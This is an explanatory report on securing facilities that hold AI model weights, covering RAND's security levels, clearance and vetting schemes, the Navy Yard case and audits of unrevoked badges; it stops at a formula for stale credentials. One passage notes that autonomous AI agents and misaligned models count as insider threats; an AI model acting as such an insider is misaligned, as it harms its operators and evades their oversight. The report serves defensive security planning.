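# Insider Credentials and Biometric Access Control at Facilities Housing Critical AI Systems

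## What an AI facility protects and how it decides who may enter

An AI data centre is one or more buildings whose computers train AI models and run them for users. The laboratories that develop the models also keep some of the material held there in their offices. Access control determines who may enter these places or log on to their machines. It includes background checks, badges, PINs, accounts, guards, and biometric locks, which recognise people by a fingerprint, face, iris or hand. These measures have to keep strangers out while letting in researchers, technicians, cleaners, guards and others every day.

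### What the building holds

The most valuable thing inside is a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the research organisation RAND (2024), cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It also gave an estimate that running a stolen copy would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). In a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, pointed out that a thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and can remove the safety training.

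Besides the weights, a facility protects accelerators, cryptographic keys and research secrets. Accelerators, the specialised chips that do the computing, are costly and hard to replace. The keys unlock weights that the operator stores in encrypted form. Research secrets are techniques that make a model better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) credits such techniques with halving the computing that language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Weights run to terabytes, but a key is a short string of characters and a good research idea may take a few sentences to explain, so a lock that stops someone from carrying out a disk does little to keep an idea from leaving.

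Much of what an AI facility protects can be stolen remotely. Of the 38 methods of stealing weights that RAND catalogued, only seven fall under unauthorised physical access. Being on site still gives an attacker opportunities that a network connection may not.

One risk is the theft of storage media. Limiting how fast data can leave a network is an important protection when the target is terabytes in size, but it doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive in a bag. In 2024 a US court sentenced a shipyard contractor for stealing almost $600,000 worth of computer equipment from the Navy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the case because the stolen equipment included hard drives.

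Someone in the room can also tamper with equipment. According to RAND, a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Intruders once posed as janitors to install keystroke recorders at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank. Attackers usually get into an air-gapped network, which has no outside connection, through devices that someone carries in. The security company ESET counted 17 families of malware that crossed such gaps on USB devices over 15 years.

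An attacker can sabotage a facility without stealing anything. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warn that the failure of a single computing node can cascade and halt a training run of several weeks, and that attacks on power or cooling can shut down service. Thiergart argued that even a rival that had caught up and had nothing left to steal would still have a motive for sabotage.

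The last advantage of being physically present is the ability to eavesdrop. Many experts think it infeasible to extract a full set of model weights from a machine's stray electromagnetic or acoustic signals, because the weights are too large, but a cryptographic key or a conversation is small enough to capture. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, and American officials did not find the device until 1952.

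Experts disagree about how much to spend against these threats. In the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the dispute was over soundproofing and signal shielding rather than locks and guards. Some experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielding were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence work thought them essential against a hostile state.

### Identity, credential, authorisation and clearance

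People use the words identity, credential, authorisation and clearance loosely, and mixing them up makes it hard to see most of the ways access control at a door can fail. For a technician who repairs cooling pumps, identity is who she is. Her credential is what she presents to prove it, such as a badge, a PIN, an account login or a fingerprint. Her authorisation is the record of which doors and systems she may use and when. Her clearance is a formal finding, by a government or an employer, that she may be trusted with a given level of sensitive access.

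Clearance, authorisation and a valid credential can each exist without the others. A technician may hold a high clearance but have no authorisation for a particular hall, because she has no work there. She may lose her clearance and still carry a badge that opens the hall the next day. If a colleague borrows the badge, the door receives a valid credential from the wrong person. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a rule on unescorted access from NIST's catalogue of security controls. The rule lists clearance, formal authorisation and need for access as separate grounds for letting someone in alone.

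Biometrics belong on the credential side of this division. A fingerprint match is evidence that the person at the sensor is the one whose print the operator recorded earlier, but not that this person still works there or ever had a legitimate reason to enter the room.

### From the personnel record to the lock

People decide whether to give the technician access, in a process that begins some days before she first reaches the door. The human resources department opens a personnel record with her name, employer, role and start date. If the post requires a clearance, a vetting officer reviews her background and grants or refuses it. Her manager then requests access for her to certain rooms, and whoever is responsible for those rooms approves or declines. Finally, a clerk compares her face with an identity document and issues a badge. Where the doors are biometric, the clerk also enrols her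 by recording her fingerprint and linking it to her name and authorisation.

In a typical installation, the approvals go into an authorisation database, which lists people, doors and hours. The database sends the relevant part of the list to the door controllers, small computers that each operate one or more locks. At the door, the technician holds her badge to a reader and puts a finger on the sensor. The reader sends the data to the system, which compares it with the stored entries for that door and hour. If they match, the controller releases the lock. In those few seconds, the equipment only applies decisions that people made earlier, perhaps years earlier.

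People still make some access decisions. A guard may open the door for someone whose badge has failed, or decide that an alarm is false. Some sites use an access vestibule, a small space between two interlocking doors that admits one verified person at a time. Under the NIST text, operators may automate the vestibule fully or have guards control how many people enter. An administrator who can edit the authorisation database has as much power over the door as a guard with a key, and so might an intruder who has broken into that database. RAND's list of attack methods includes evading physical access control, partly because cameras, alarms and digital locks are themselves computers.

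The last human decision, to cancel the technician's access when her job ends, may be the most important. Somebody has to notice that the job has ended, close the record and cancel the access, because a controller cannot detect by itself that the reason for an authorisation has gone. Many controllers also keep their own copy of the list so that doors still work when the network fails, and a cancellation has to reach every copy before it takes full effect.

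### Who counts as an insider

An insider is a person who has, or has had, authorised access to an organisation's premises, systems or information. This definition includes people who no longer have access, but official descriptions can be narrower. Guo and Tomlinson name employees, contractors and administrators, who might steal, sabotage or accidentally expose something, but do not mention people who have left. They do count autonomous AI agents as insiders. Thiergart and colleagues likewise treat a misaligned model as a distinct form of insider threat, though badge readers cannot address it.

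The 2024 catalogue of attacks on weights had no separate entry for former staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added one in 2026 because so much research knowledge exists only in researchers' heads. The experts they consulted judged that even the least capable class of attacker could exploit this risk.

Current staff, contractors and former employees differ mainly in how well the facility can keep track of them. A current employee is on the payroll, and a manager will usually notice an absence. Another company may hold a contractor's personnel record. If that company dismisses the contractor or moves them to another site, the facility learns of it only if someone reports it. A former employee has no right to enter, so any badge or account that still works is a stale credential. Former employees also keep what they know of the building, its routines and the people in it, which the facility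 cannot revoke.

An outsider with an insider's credentials can open the same doors as the insider. RAND observed that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who pose as them, which is one practical reason to plan for insider threats even where management trusts all its staff.

### Five security levels

Discussions of AI security now commonly use the SL1 to SL5 scale, which RAND published in 2024 after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Levels SL1 to SL4 each describe a system that can probably withstand a given class of attacker, while SL5 describes one that could only plausibly be claimed to withstand most operations by its class of attacker. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The table lists the attackers' resources, as reprinted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, and some of the measures for buildings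 and people from the 2024 benchmarks.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the operation | Measures added for buildings and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Ordinary security of a cloud provider's data centre |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Guards; entry for authorised people only; a log of visitors |
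| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has far less money and skill but significant access | Guards or locks at all times; sweeps for intruders and hidden devices; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | More guards; a log of all access; no personal devices near the weights; occasional integrity tests of staff |
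| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Supervised access for everyone; rigorous inspection of devices |

The scale first covers insiders at SL3. RAND left them out of SL2, while noting that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level, so a company can fully meet SL2 without planning for a dishonest employee. SL3 calls for reducing the number of people who can reach the weights and giving the rest only narrow software interfaces that make copying difficult. At SL4 and SL5, the insider may be acting for a state, since intelligence agencies can bribe or threaten an employee, or train a candidate and wait for the company to hire that person.

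The levels are based on expert judgement, and the study states plainly that they are not a compliance standard. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but agreed less on the higher levels. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A few believed the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and a few believed nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The study is firm that spending on network security does not make up for gaps in physical or personnel security, because an attacker can reach the weights through any of the three.

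Outsiders can largely only guess which security level companies have reached. Thiergart said in May 2025 that no company states its level publicly, and estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. A later commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, put them at roughly SL3. If Thiergart's estimate was right, most had only begun to reach SL3, the level that takes insiders into account.

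Several groups have since built on the scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended it to research secrets and introduced biometric access control for high-risk areas at level 4. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, called for a national effort to reach the top level, which the 2024 study had judged impossible at the time. The programme of a July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026) included talks on standards for SL3 and SL5 and on a framework from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Official guidance is less developed on physical access and personnel than on computer security. Guo and Tomlinson cover the computing environment and leave the site perimeter, the building and the personnel to separate work.

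In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published a preliminary draft that is the most detailed attempt so far to say what SL5 would require of a building. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that draws on AI laboratories, data centre operators and government security specialists and wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. They assume the adversary in the bottom row of the table. The draft is an overlay, a set of additions to NIST's existing catalogue of controls, and this first version covers only what organisations must plan years ahead, such as construction. It divides a facility into Red Zones and Black Zones. A Red Zone is a hardened enclosure built to rules that US intelligence agencies use for their own secret rooms. Any system with a network path to protected information must be inside one. A Black Zone has no such path, though it may be in the same building.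 A remote office in San Francisco with a terminal on the protected network therefore needs a Red Zone as much as the data hall does. The draft also sorts staff into five vetting tiers and sets rules for entering Red Zones.

### How the chain fails

Three kinds of failure can defeat this arrangement even when the walls are sound. First, a departed employee's credential can keep working because some database, controller or account never received the cancellation. Second, a biometric lock can admit the wrong person, either because the system cannot distinguish two people's features or because someone has presented a copy, such as a mask or an artificial fingerprint. Third, a person with a genuine credential, a current authorisation and a proper clearance can misuse their access. In that case every machine has worked correctly, and only other people, or limits on what one person can do alone,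 can stop the insider from reaching the weights.

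## Security clearances and what remains of them after a person leaves

A security clearance is a judgement about a person, based on the evidence available on a particular date. Governments developed clearances to protect state secrets, and designers of vetting schemes for AI companies now borrow heavily from the US system. There is also a long public record of how clearances in that system can continue to give people access after the reasons for granting them no longer apply.

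### What a clearance certifies

A US agency first rates how much damage someone in a given post could do, and the rating determines how deeply candidates for that post are investigated. The *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, direct agencies to use a common tool for this rating. Investigators then examine the candidate's history, and an adjudicator weighs the results against national guidelines. If the decision is favourable, the person becomes eligible for classified information up to a given level, such as Secret or Top Secret.

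"Having a clearance" usually means that an agency has found a person eligible for access to classified information, which does not by itself entitle them to see any of it. Executive Order 13526, which governs classified information, also requires the person to have signed a nondisclosure agreement and to need the particular information for their work. Whoever holds the information decides whether the person has this "need to know". The Defense Department's clearance database, the Defense Information System for Security (DISS), records eligibility and access separately.

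Controlling access at the door blurs the distinction between holding a clearance and having a need to know. The *Introduction to National Security Adjudication Glossary*, a Defense Department training text, defines access as the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of national security information. Under that definition, a person may have access just by being where the information is kept, if nothing there stops them from learning it. A guard who admits a cleared visitor to a room with papers on the desks and diagrams on the whiteboards has in effect also decided that the visitor needs to know what they contain.

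### What should happen on departure

For companies that do classified work, the rules are in the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, a federal regulation. When a cleared employee resigns, retires or is dismissed, the process should run roughly like this:

1. The manager or the human resources department tells the company's security officer, and the company reports the end of the employment to the government.
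2. The security officer debriefs the employee, collects any classified material and explains that the duty of secrecy outlasts the job.
3. The employee signs the debriefing acknowledgement on Standard Form 312, the nondisclosure agreement they signed when they first gained access. The signature confirms that they have returned everything, and that they will report to the FBI anyone who tries to get classified information out of them.
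4. The security officer enters the debriefing in DISS, which ends the recorded access, and removes the person from the company's list of cleared staff.

Civil servants and service members receive a similar briefing and sign a similar statement. None of these steps cancels a badge, because DISS does not control the doors.

The steps taken when a person leaves don't erase their eligibility. Under federal investigative standards dating from 1997, an agency can restore access to someone who has been away for less than two years if their last investigation is still current. The agency reviews an updated questionnaire and relevant records, and orders a new investigation only if something in them raises doubt. The current reform programme, Trusted Workforce 2.0, keeps a separate procedure for people who return, called re-establishment of trust. Retirement doesn't give even the most senior officers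 a standing right of entry. For example, the Department of the Air Force's personnel security manual sets specific requirements for giving retired generals one-time access.

How much anyone knows about a former employee during those two years depends on continuous vetting, a system of automated checks on criminal, financial and other records. It has replaced the full reinvestigations that cleared people used to undergo every five or ten years. *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), guidance from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), confirms that reinvestigations of contractors have ended. Contractors must instead submit a new questionnaire every five years, whatever their level of eligibility. A promised report listing who is due has no release date, so security officers have to work out the names themselves.

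The guidance has no procedure for monitoring people who have left. Enrolment generally requires a current sponsoring agency or employer, so someone who leaves cleared work altogether would usually stop being monitored while their eligibility stays on the record. Monitoring can also lapse when someone moves directly between cleared jobs, because agencies do not yet recognise each other's enrolments. If DCSA cannot confirm that a person is enrolled, it asks for a new questionnaire, which is a reasonable safeguard but relies on the person to report what has changed.

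### How a clearance can admit the wrong person

The simplest failure is leaving a person's access in place after their clearance lapses. Auditors at the US Departments of Energy and Homeland Security have found badges and accounts that were still active after their holders had left their jobs.

A site also takes a risk if it accepts another organisation's word for a clearance. STIG Viewer's *Validation Procedures for Security Clearance Issuance (Classified Systems and/or Physical Access Granted)* (2025) reproduces a Defense Department inspection checklist item under which organisations should generally confirm the clearances of employees, visitors and foreign nationals in official databases such as DISS. This protects a site against a forged letter or an honest mistake, but not against an error in the official record.

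In April 2014, the Defense Department's inspector general published *An Assessment of Contractor Personnel Security Clearance Processes in the Four Defense Intelligence Agencies*. According to the Washington Examiner's *Poor security policies put national security at risk at defense intelligence agencies*, the inspector general reviewed 128 contractors whom the agencies' own inspectors had investigated, mostly for misconduct such as fraudulent timesheets. Most held the highest levels of clearance. Fifty-seven kept their clearances after the investigations, and an agency database carried a warning for only ten of them, so anyone who looked up the other 47 would have seen no sign of a problem. The agencies did not suspend or debar any of the 128 from government contracts.

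The records stayed clean partly because the department does not adjudicate a contractor's clearance after the contractor's employer dismisses them, so no finding reaches the database. Agencies also often chose to bar a person from a site informally, which left the person looking eligible to every other site. The practice appeared to the inspector general to be "a deliberate effort to avoid personnel security adjudication" and the due process that comes with it. As a result, the next employer received no warning, and the accused had no chance to answer.

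These figures don't measure how common dangerous contractors are, because all 128 were already under investigation, and padding a timesheet is much less serious than espionage. The report also predates the present database and continuous vetting. But the weakness it describes, that known problems with a worker aren't passed on when the worker moves, matters more as people move more often. The *TW 2.0 Implementation Strategy* (2022) from PAC, the council that leads federal vetting reform, lists easier movement of workers among its aims. When workers move more easily, new sites rely more heavily on old sites' decisions about them.

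A person can also change while their clearance stays valid. On 16 September 2013 Aaron Alexis, a computer technician working for a Navy subcontractor, entered the Washington Navy Yard with a valid pass and a dismantled shotgun in his bag. He killed twelve people before police shot him dead. Two official reviews reconstructed his history that autumn: a Navy investigation under Admiral John Richardson, and *Security From Within*, an independent review that Paul Stockton and Eric Olson led for the Secretary of Defense.

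The Navy had granted Alexis Secret eligibility in 2008. He had been arrested in Seattle in 2004 for shooting out the tyres of a car, but the background report the Navy relied on did not mention the gun. More arrests followed during his service. He left the Navy in January 2011 and joined the subcontractor, The Experts, about twenty months later. That was within the two-year window, so his eligibility was still valid, and the rules at the time did not require a Secret clearance to be reinvestigated for ten years.

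In August 2013, while working in Newport, Rhode Island, Alexis told police that people were following him and using a microwave machine to send vibrations through his body. The police told the local naval station. His employer withdrew his access but restored it two days later, and did not report the episode to the government because it judged the information to be rumour. Richardson's team concluded that the Navy would have revoked his authorisation to enter secure facilities if what the company knew had been reported and properly assessed.

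That conclusion has the benefit of hindsight. A formal revocation might not have come within the five or so weeks that remained, but a suspension could have. Stockton and Olson criticised the department for guarding its perimeter as though everyone inside were safe, and recommended continuous evaluation of cleared staff. Continuous vetting has since put much of their advice into effect. It would probably have picked up an arrest, but the Newport police did not arrest Alexis, so a search of criminal records might well have missed the clearest warning, which his managers knew about.

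### Vetting levels for AI companies

Most people who work at AI companies hold no government clearance and cannot apply for one on their own. A clearance requires a government sponsor and classified work, and a commercial developer's model weights are generally trade secrets rather than classified information. An AI company that wants to vet its staff therefore has to assess them itself.

The most developed proposal for approximating a government clearance programme at a private company is in the draft standard for SL5, the highest of the five security levels. Thiergart and colleagues call the proposal the strongest approximation that private companies can feasibly run. Under the draft, a company assigns every position one of five Sensitivity Levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how close the position is to the most capable models and to security-critical infrastructure, and reviews the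 assignments every year.

| Level | Obligations the employee accepts | Screening and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (baseline corporate access) | Standard nondisclosure agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring | Background disclosure form; periodic criminal checks and account audits; rescreening every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | As SenL-1 | As SenL-1, with more frequent rescreening |
| SenL-3 | Also reports foreign contacts; accepts limits on second jobs | Closer monitoring; more frequent rescreening |
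| SenL-4 | Also gives notice of travel; acknowledges that some actions need two people's approval | Adds interviews with the employee and with referees |
| SenL-5 (custodians of the weights) | Also follows special rules for custodians; accepts restrictions after leaving | Intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems; rescreening every 13 months |

Everyone, including people at SenL-1, fills in what the draft calls a "Private SF-86". The original SF-86 is the government's long questionnaire on a person's past, and the private version relies on sources that a company can lawfully consult. The company screens people again when they move to a more sensitive role or when monitoring turns up a warning sign. New staff can start work before their vetting is complete if the company adds other safeguards in the meantime. Only people at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort.

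The intervals at the bottom and top levels differ by only five months, so interviews and monitoring do much more to distinguish the levels. The government requires a questionnaire only every five years, but it keeps searching records in between, including some that no company can access. Comparing thirteen months with five years therefore makes the private scheme look stricter than it is.

Thiergart and colleagues apply restrictions after employment only at SenL-5 and leave the content of those restrictions to a separate framework document. This is because they concentrate on custody of the weights. A researcher at SenL-3 or SenL-4 may leave with a training technique worth nearly as much to a rival as the weights, bound only by a nondisclosure agreement. Courts might not enforce tougher terms, since California, where several leading laboratories are based, voids most agreements that stop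 people from working for a competitor. Even an enforceable restriction only gives the company grounds to sue, which may not worry someone working for a foreign intelligence service.

### Whether private vetting can suffice

The draft leaves open whether a company's own vetting can be good enough for SL5 or whether government must take part. A later version of the screening rules, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, describes two routes. In one, government investigators and adjudicators vet the staff under a formal partnership. The task force considers this the strongest assurance, but it needs the government's agreement and perhaps new legislation. In the other, companies apply the Sensitivity Levels themselves.

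The case for government vetting rests on the adversary assumed at SL5, a state that can spend years preparing a candidate with a genuine degree and referees who will vouch for them. A company can telephone the referees but cannot search intelligence files to learn who they are. Lying on the government's SF-86 is a federal crime, whereas an applicant who lies on a private form will usually lose no more than the job. Federal law also bars most private employers from using lie detectors, which several intelligence agencies use in their own vetting, although the scientific evidence for them is weak.

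State law narrows a company's options further. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the monitoring they propose is feasible in states with strict privacy rules, and they name three statutes. California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act regulates background reports on a person's character and way of life, and the SenL-4 interviews have a similar purpose. The California Privacy Rights Act gives employees rights over the data their employer holds on them. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a fingerprint or a face scan.

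Citizenship is a problem for both government and private schemes. With narrow exceptions, the US government grants clearances only to citizens, and AI laboratories employ many noncitizens. A government scheme on the usual terms could shut out some of the researchers who built the systems it was meant to protect. A private scheme can include them, but Thiergart and colleagues have yet to settle what would count as equivalent screening for someone whose records are abroad. A company could not easily limit access to citizens either, because US law generally forbids employers to turn away permanent residents and refugees for lack of citizenship unless a law, an executive order or a government contract requires it.

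Civil-liberty objections also apply to both government and company vetting. Government vetting would give officials a say in who may do research at a private company. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts have rarely second-guessed a refusal since. Still, a person who is refused normally receives written reasons and can appeal. An employee whom a company quietly moves off a project may get no reasons and no appeal, much like the contractors whom the intelligence agencies barred informally. Monitoring can also discourage people from seeking medical help if they fear it will count against them.

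Supporters of private vetting can point out that it is available now and that government vetting passed Alexis. Speed is another argument for it, but a weaker one now that DCSA says AI is cutting background checks from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). An official said the software makes very small decisions and then brings the result to a human. Faster checks do not resolve the questions of legal authority and citizenship.

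In Britain the government vets people who need clearance for sensitive contracts, and their employers are then responsible for what the scheme calls aftercare. This includes continuing monitoring, welfare and disciplinary procedures, and annual forms. The UK Government's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance* (2021) describes how officials assess whether a company is fit to provide it. Such a scheme puts responsibility on the managers who see an employee every day, and a failure at that level let Alexis keep his pass.

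Government could take the smaller step of sharing information with companies that do their own vetting. The SL5 Task Force accepts that its Sensitivity Levels "would benefit greatly" from this. Private screening may well be enough for the lower levels. But for the few people who can reach the weights on their own, it is hard to see how a company could detect a candidate planted by a state without at least a warning from an intelligence service. Such a warning may rest on secret evidence, so an employee could lose a post without learning why. Any such scheme would therefore need some form of appeal.

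*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research. It lists vetting adapted to sensitive AI work among the tasks that government and companies should share, but vetting is not one of the ten areas that the participants rated most important.

Washington's main AI announcements of September 2026 did not address staff screening. On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies, among them Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord on frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it calls for internal controls on models, a company team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these terms concerns staff screening, although an auditor could choose to examine it. An executive order of the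 same day replaces the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the president's science adviser has 60 days to draft a legal definition. An earlier order, from June, provides for vetting models rather than staff. SecurityWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order That Invites Vetting of Top AI Models* says developers may volunteer a new system for up to a month of national security checks before its release.

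## How badges and accounts outlive the job

When someone leaves a job, someone else has to cancel their badges and accounts in every system that accepts them. This is called revocation. The revocation delay is the time between when a person stops needing access and when the last door or system stops admitting them. US government auditors have tried to measure how common stale credentials are, and two recent court cases concern people who accessed their former employers' data after leaving.

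### From the manager's notice to the card

Suppose a technician who repairs cooling pumps resigns and works her last shift on a Friday. Typically, her manager tells the personnel department, which closes her record and informs the badge office. The office cancels her badge in the identity system, the central database of people and their credentials, and that system sends a new list to the door controllers. She hands in her badge, and the office destroys it. Meanwhile, an administrator disables her computer accounts.

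Much of the delay can arise before anyone tells the badge office that an employee has left. The US Department of Homeland Security had no adequate way to ensure that managers promptly told security officials about departures, according to an audit described in The Intercept's *Department of Homeland Security Can't Even Secure Its Buildings* (2022). Officials at the Department of Energy's headquarters claimed that their security officers processed 95% of clearance terminations within two working days of receiving written notice. The department's Office of Inspector General could not confirm this, according to its report *Personnel Security Clearances and Badge Access Controls for Separated Employees* (2021). If the claim is right, most of the delay at headquarters came from the people who should have sent the notice.

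If the technician is a contractor, the facility may have no personnel record of her to close, and contractors can be a large part of the workforce. FCW's *IG* (2018), a news report on an earlier Homeland Security audit, reports that contractors were about one in four of the people whose cards the department revoked in fiscal 2016, or just over 22,000. The auditors thought the true number was probably higher because the department tracked contractors' cards so poorly. A standard clause in federal contracts requires contractors to return their cards, but the Energy Department's directives did not refer to it.

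The databases may also not be connected. At Energy headquarters the personnel, badge and clearance systems did not exchange data, so staff passed paperwork between offices. Names did not always match, because some systems recorded middle names inconsistently or used aliases instead of legal names. In early 2018 the department's monthly comparison failed to match more than half of its clearance holders to the employee system. If a clerk has to cancel access for Katherine A. Jones and finds only Kate Jones, the clerk must work out whether they are the same person, while an automatic comparison may return no match.

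It was also unclear who was supposed to make the update. The training course for the federal card database assigned it to human resources, while security officials at headquarters thought it belonged to the programme offices and sites. Any "sponsor" in the database could change any employee's record across the whole department, so no particular person was at fault when a record was not updated.

The cancellation can also fail to reach a door controller that is cut off from the network and still using its old list. Some battery-powered locks have no permanent connection, so staff have to bring the update to them. The badge office's screen may show a card as cancelled even though it still opens a door. The operator will find out only if the controllers report which list they hold or somebody tries a cancelled card.

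A single card can also keep working for one purpose after it has been deactivated for another. Most US federal staff carry a Personal Identity Verification (PIV) card, which opens doors and holds digital keys for logging on to computers. Homeland Security told its auditors that it had deactivated the network keys on former employees' cards, but the auditors still concluded that unauthorised people could get into its buildings.

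Collecting the card protects against mistakes in all the earlier steps, since a leaver without a card has nothing to present to the reader. A lock that relies on a fingerprint alone lacks this fallback because there is nothing to collect. If nobody collects the card, it still won't open any electronic lock once every controller has the cancellation, though a guard who only glances at it may let the holder through. A former employee can therefore usually badge in only if nobody fully cancelled the card and nobody took it back.

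Accounts fail much as badges do, but there are more of them. The technician may have one login for email, another for the maintenance system and a third that a supplier set up for her. Disabling her central account leaves the separately managed ones active. Many services also give a device a digital token after the user logs in, so that she doesn't have to enter her password every time. If a service accepts the token without rechecking the account, it may keep admitting that device after an administrator disables the account.

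### The Energy Department audit

The Energy Department's inspector general checked how these steps were carried out for people who had left between October 2015 and May 2018. Auditors searched USAccess, the federal card database, for 10,129 names and found 5,803. They looked more closely at the 2,703 who had worked at headquarters or in Albuquerque, New Mexico. The Albuquerque group included staff of Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear weapons laboratory that a contractor runs for the department.

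Officials had not fully updated the database for 1,059 of the 2,703 people (39%). In 303 cases nobody had marked the card as destroyed, and for 199 of those cards (66%) the auditors found no record that anyone had retrieved and destroyed them. The auditors also checked 235 clearances and found that the department had not ended 70 of them (30%) within the four working days its rules allow.

The 199 missing cards were 66% of the 303 cards already in doubt, but only about 7% of all the leavers checked. The 39% also overstates the danger. In 756 of the 1,059 cases, only the employment status was out of date; the database showed the card as destroyed, and as far as anyone could tell the person no longer had one.

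That leaves almost 200 cards that former staff may have kept. Many people who had left headquarters more than a year earlier were still listed as active in both the local badge system and USAccess. One had left in November 2016 and was still listed as active in both in July 2018. That person and several others could have used their cards until November 2020, when the cards expired.

The results differed greatly between sites. The table combines federal and contractor staff at headquarters; the last column covers the contractor's employees at Sandia.

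| | Headquarters | Albuquerque federal staff | Sandia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leavers checked | 1,997 | 179 | 527 |
| Database not fully updated | 928 (46%) | 37 (21%) | 94 (18%) |
| No evidence of the card's destruction | 197 (10%) | 2 (1%) | 0 |
| Clearance not ended within four working days | 44 of 105 (42%) | 17 of 65 (26%) | 9 of 65 (14%) |
| Clearance not ended within 90 days | 24 of 105 (23%) | 1 of 65 (2%) | 1 of 65 (2%) |

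Sandia used software that linked its badge and personnel systems and could read the department's clearance database. It also had designated representatives who told security officials about changes in people's access rights. Its staff had not recorded the destruction of 76 cards in USAccess, but the laboratory's own log showed that they had destroyed them all. The auditors credited the automation and the clearer division of duties.

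That explanation is plausible, although headquarters and a weapons laboratory differ in many other ways. Sandia's history gives it some support, because a 2006 inspection found the laboratory's controls over badges and clearances inadequate. A long tradition of strictness alone therefore can't explain its later record.

The good result covers only part of Sandia, however. Auditors could match just 27% of its leavers to USAccess, mainly because the laboratory gave uncleared staff local badges instead of federal cards. Across the department, auditors left 4,326 names unchecked because they could not match them, and more than 1,000 of those people appeared in the clearance database. Auditors also chose the clearance sample by judgement rather than at random, so its percentages describe only the 235 cases in it.

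The audit includes one known entry by a former employee. An official saw a man who had left headquarters enter the building and go to his work space in a restricted area. Nobody had recovered his card or updated his record. Security staff learned of the visit because a witness recognised him and reported it, and they contacted him and got the badge back without further trouble. An automatic reader cannot distinguish a card like his from any employee's, so a visit that no colleague noticed might never have been discovered.

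### The Homeland Security audit

The Homeland Security audit covered far more people, 137,375 cardholders who left the department between fiscal years 2018 and 2021, but could establish less about each of them. The department's plan called for revoking a card within 18 hours. FEDagent's *DHS Lags on Deactivating Access for Former Employees, Contractors* reports that the department revoked 51% of the cards in that time and 22% late, and may never have revoked the other 27%.

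The last group contains more than 36,000 cards, but some may no longer have worked. Some officials told the auditors that they had deliberately left the revocation date blank after revoking a card, because filling it in made reports so large that the identity system slowed down. A blank date could mean either a working card or a revoked one. The auditors wrote that they could not conclusively determine whether officials had revoked access promptly or at all. The department accepted that there was a problem but disputed its size.

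The missing dates are themselves a weakness. If a dismissed employee makes threats, a security officer needs to know that day whether the employee's card still opens the building, and can't tell from the database if the date is missing. The people in the audit whose cards had stayed active too long included some whom the department had fired, some who had failed background checks, and others who had retired or died.

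The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (OIG) warned in an audit that former staff could get into the department's buildings. This is a weaker finding than the Energy Department's, which involved an actual case. The Intercept counted the Homeland Security audit as the fourth of its kind since 2007, and the OIG's summary page lists all six of the audit's recommendations as open.

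HSToday, a homeland security news site, reports on an audit of accounts at US Citizenship and Immigration Services that drew a statistical sample of people who had left in fiscal 2021. Of 297 leavers, 98 (33%) could still reach the agency's network more than 24 hours after departure, and 48 of them could do so for at least 22 days. Because the audit used a statistical sample, its result is the easiest of these to generalise, though only to that agency and year.

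Outdated access can be harder to catch when people change posts than when they leave. People who transfer still come to work and need a badge, so nothing prompts anyone to check which doors and accounts they no longer need. The immigration agency had no adequate process for checking access after an internal transfer. The Department of Homeland Security OIG's *FEMA Should Improve Controls to Restrict Unauthorized Access* (2023) found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency had been slow to remove or adjust access when people left or changed posts. An engineer at an AI laboratory who transfers from the team that stores the model weights to one that builds a consumer product may keep the old team's access.

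All these audits cover government agencies. Commercial data centres also hire auditors, but they generally share the reports only with customers who agree to keep them confidential, so there is little public evidence on whether they do better. A company with one modern personnel system may well avoid the paperwork that slowed Energy headquarters. But a data centre with many contractors and several tenants, each keeping its own staff list, would have some of the same difficulties.

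### Estimating how many stale credentials are live

A simple formula gives the number of stale credentials that are live at a site on an average day:

**live stale credentials = departures per day × mean revocation delay in days**

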